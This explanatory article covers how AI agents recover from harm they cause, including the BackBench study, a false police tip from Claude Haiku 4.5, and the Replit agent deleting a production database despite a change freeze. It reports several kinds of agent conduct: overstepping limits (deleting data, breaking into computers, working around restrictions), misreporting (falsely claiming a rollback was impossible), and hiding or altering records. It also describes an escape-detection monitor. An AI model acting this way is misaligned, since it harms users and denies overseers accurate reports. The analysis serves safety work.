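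The researchers tested three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base version starts work without choosing between plans. In the other two, Sonnet first writes ten candidate plans and another model picks one. In the rubric version, GPT-4.1 compares every pair of plans using the eight criteria and picks the plan that wins most often. In the reward-model version, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scores each plan. The researchers had trained it on the 1,130 human judgements in less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

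Thirty people then watched videos of two versions attempting the same task and chose the better recovery. The researchers converted these choices into ratings like chess Elo ratings, in which a player who leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). They also had GPT-4.1 judge written summaries of the recoveries.

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | People prefer the first | GPT-4.1 prefers the first |
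|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model against base version | 120 | 67% | 67% |
| Rubric against base version | 75 | 61% | 75% |
| Reward model against rubric | 45 | 57% | 40% |

Choosing from several plans clearly helped, especially when the agent had only 15 steps. There is only weak evidence that the reward model chooses better than the rubric. Its 45-point lead is within the margin of error, and GPT-4.1 ranked the rubric version first. GPT-4.1 may have ranked it first because GPT-4.1 had also picked the plans for that version.

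These figures measure preference between recoveries, not how often any version made the computer safe. A recovery can be better than its rival and still leave the malicious program running. Communication is one of the eight criteria, but the researchers limited it in BackBench by telling the planning model that it had no credentials for emailing the user or anyone else affected.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

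*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* assumes that a perfect classifier labels every state as harmful or safe. In BackBench, the agent's instructions state that it has done something harmful and describe what happened. This lets the researchers study recovery separately from detection, but in practice detection can take far longer than repair.

During an Anthropic test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It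 told the police on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October according to Landymore. The police, who were told at least 81 days after the tip was submitted, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the police's own safeguards limited the damage. The agent probably had no reason to try to repair the harm, because submitting the form completed the task it had set itself. Even if it had recognised the mistake, a correction sent through the same form might well have been marked as spam too. Someone at Anthropic had to contact the police directly.

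Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal and does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic notified each government agency involved. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

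Such cases are hard to find afterwards because agents produce so many records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computers during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, so an incident from January 2026 emerged only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it learned of the police tip, which it considers much less severe than those incidents. A separate log of every form, message and payment that an agent sends would give people far less to check.

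### Damage that the agent misjudges

An agent that knows it has done harm may still misjudge how much. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live records. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from production ones.

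If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them. People stop trying to recover data when they are wrongly told that none of it can be restored, just as they do when wrongly told that all of it has been. The agent could have tested its claim by looking for a backup and restoring it to a separate copy of the database, where a failed restore would do no damage.

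BackBench would not reliably reveal this kind of mistake, because it gives each agent a written description of the computer's state. An agent in Lemkin's case would have had to find out for itself which backups existed and what they covered.

### From stopping to verifying

The two incidents and the study's marking instructions for GPT-4.1 suggest a sensible order for a recovery, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

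1. Stop. The agent abandons its original task and halts any harm that is still going on, using the least drastic step that works. Disconnecting an infected computer is easier to reverse than wiping it.
2. Preserve evidence. The agent saves the relevant logs, the damaged files and a record of its own actions before it changes anything that might overwrite them.
3. Tell those affected. The message says what happened, when it happened and what the agent doesn't yet know.
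4. Repair. The agent chooses among the possible routes, with the affected people's preferences in mind, and checks each step for new side effects.
5. Verify. The agent, or preferably a separate program or person, checks that the harm has ended and that nothing else has broken.

Telling people before the repair takes time, but they may know about a backup, or may already have acted on the harmful change. If the harm is still spreading, the agent should contain it first. For example, more people may open the spreadsheet in the public channel every minute it stays there. Even then, the agent should spend a few seconds saving the message and any record of who has opened the file. If it deletes the message first, the company may never find out whose details were exposed, or to whom.

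A repair can also seem complete when it isn't. In an example from the marking instructions, an agent resets the password of a compromised account but doesn't end the open sessions, so an attacker who is already logged in stays logged in. Checks are also useful before a repair. One person who watched the BackBench videos preferred an agent because it made sure that a suspicious process was not an ordinary video-conversion program before stopping it, and then confirmed that the process had stopped.

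### When to hand over

An agent that has just done harm because of a mistaken belief may rely on the same belief when it plans the repair. Replit's agent was wrong about what it was allowed to change, and then about what the platform could restore.

Whether the agent should wait for a person depends on how fast the harm is growing and how badly a repair could go wrong. Suppose the harm grows by h units per minute, a person can take over in t minutes, and an immediate repair by the agent has a probability q of causing a further loss W. If the person's repair would be safe and the agent's would otherwise work, waiting is better when

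h × t < q × W.

With h = 1, t = 10, q = 0.05 and W = 1,000, waiting allows 10 units of harm and the agent's repair has an expected harm of 50, so the agent should wait. If nobody is available for eight hours, waiting allows 480 units. The agent can then look for a reversible step that stops the harm, such as disconnecting the computer, and leave the risky part of the repair until someone arrives.

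In practice the agent will rarely know q, and its estimate deserves little trust right after a mistake. It also has simpler reasons to hand over the repair if it can't tell what it has damaged, if its first repair has failed, or if the repair requires an irreversible step or access it doesn't have. Harm to people outside the organisation, such as the Philadelphia police, usually calls for a person who can answer questions and take responsibility.

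Lacking the access needed for a repair is especially risky when an agent is reluctant to give up. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An agent that did this while repairing a database might use a colleague's password to reach the backups, adding a security breach to the data loss.

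Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works well in a test, where an unfinished task rarely matters. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records, ending its task could leave some records in the old location and some in the new, so the designer also has to provide a safe stopping point.

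The person who takes over needs to know what the agent did, what it has already tried to repair, where the evidence is and which processes are still running. Without this information, they may repeat a failed repair or overwrite the only remaining copy.

### Repairs that hide the damage

Suppose an agent deletes a shop's database in the afternoon, restores the previous night's backup and carries on without telling anyone. The shop's website works again, but the day's orders are missing, and nobody knows to contact the customers. The developer also doesn't learn that the agent has permission to delete the database, so it can happen again.

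An agent may learn to hide damage if people judge it only by how things look when it finishes. Similarly, an agent penalized for lasting changes benefits from offsetting a mistake whether or not it reports the mistake. The formal objective for harm recovery doesn't fully solve this problem. It can reward an agent for communicating, but its definition of a safe state doesn't require anyone to know what happened.

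The evidence on whether current models conceal harm is mixed. Anthropic assessed four security incidents in September 2026 and found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions and in some cases tried to stop the task. But case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. An agent that did either during a repair could mislead the people checking its work.

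Designers can make concealment harder by keeping an agent's action log where the agent can't edit it and requiring the agent to report every repair, including successful ones. A separate program can then compare the reports with the log. Designers also need to set penalties carefully, because an agent that loses more points for a reported mistake than for an undiscovered one has a reason to keep quiet. BackBench also warns that recovery tools could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If developers still record every successful repair as an incident, they can tell from a rise in repairs that prevention is failing.
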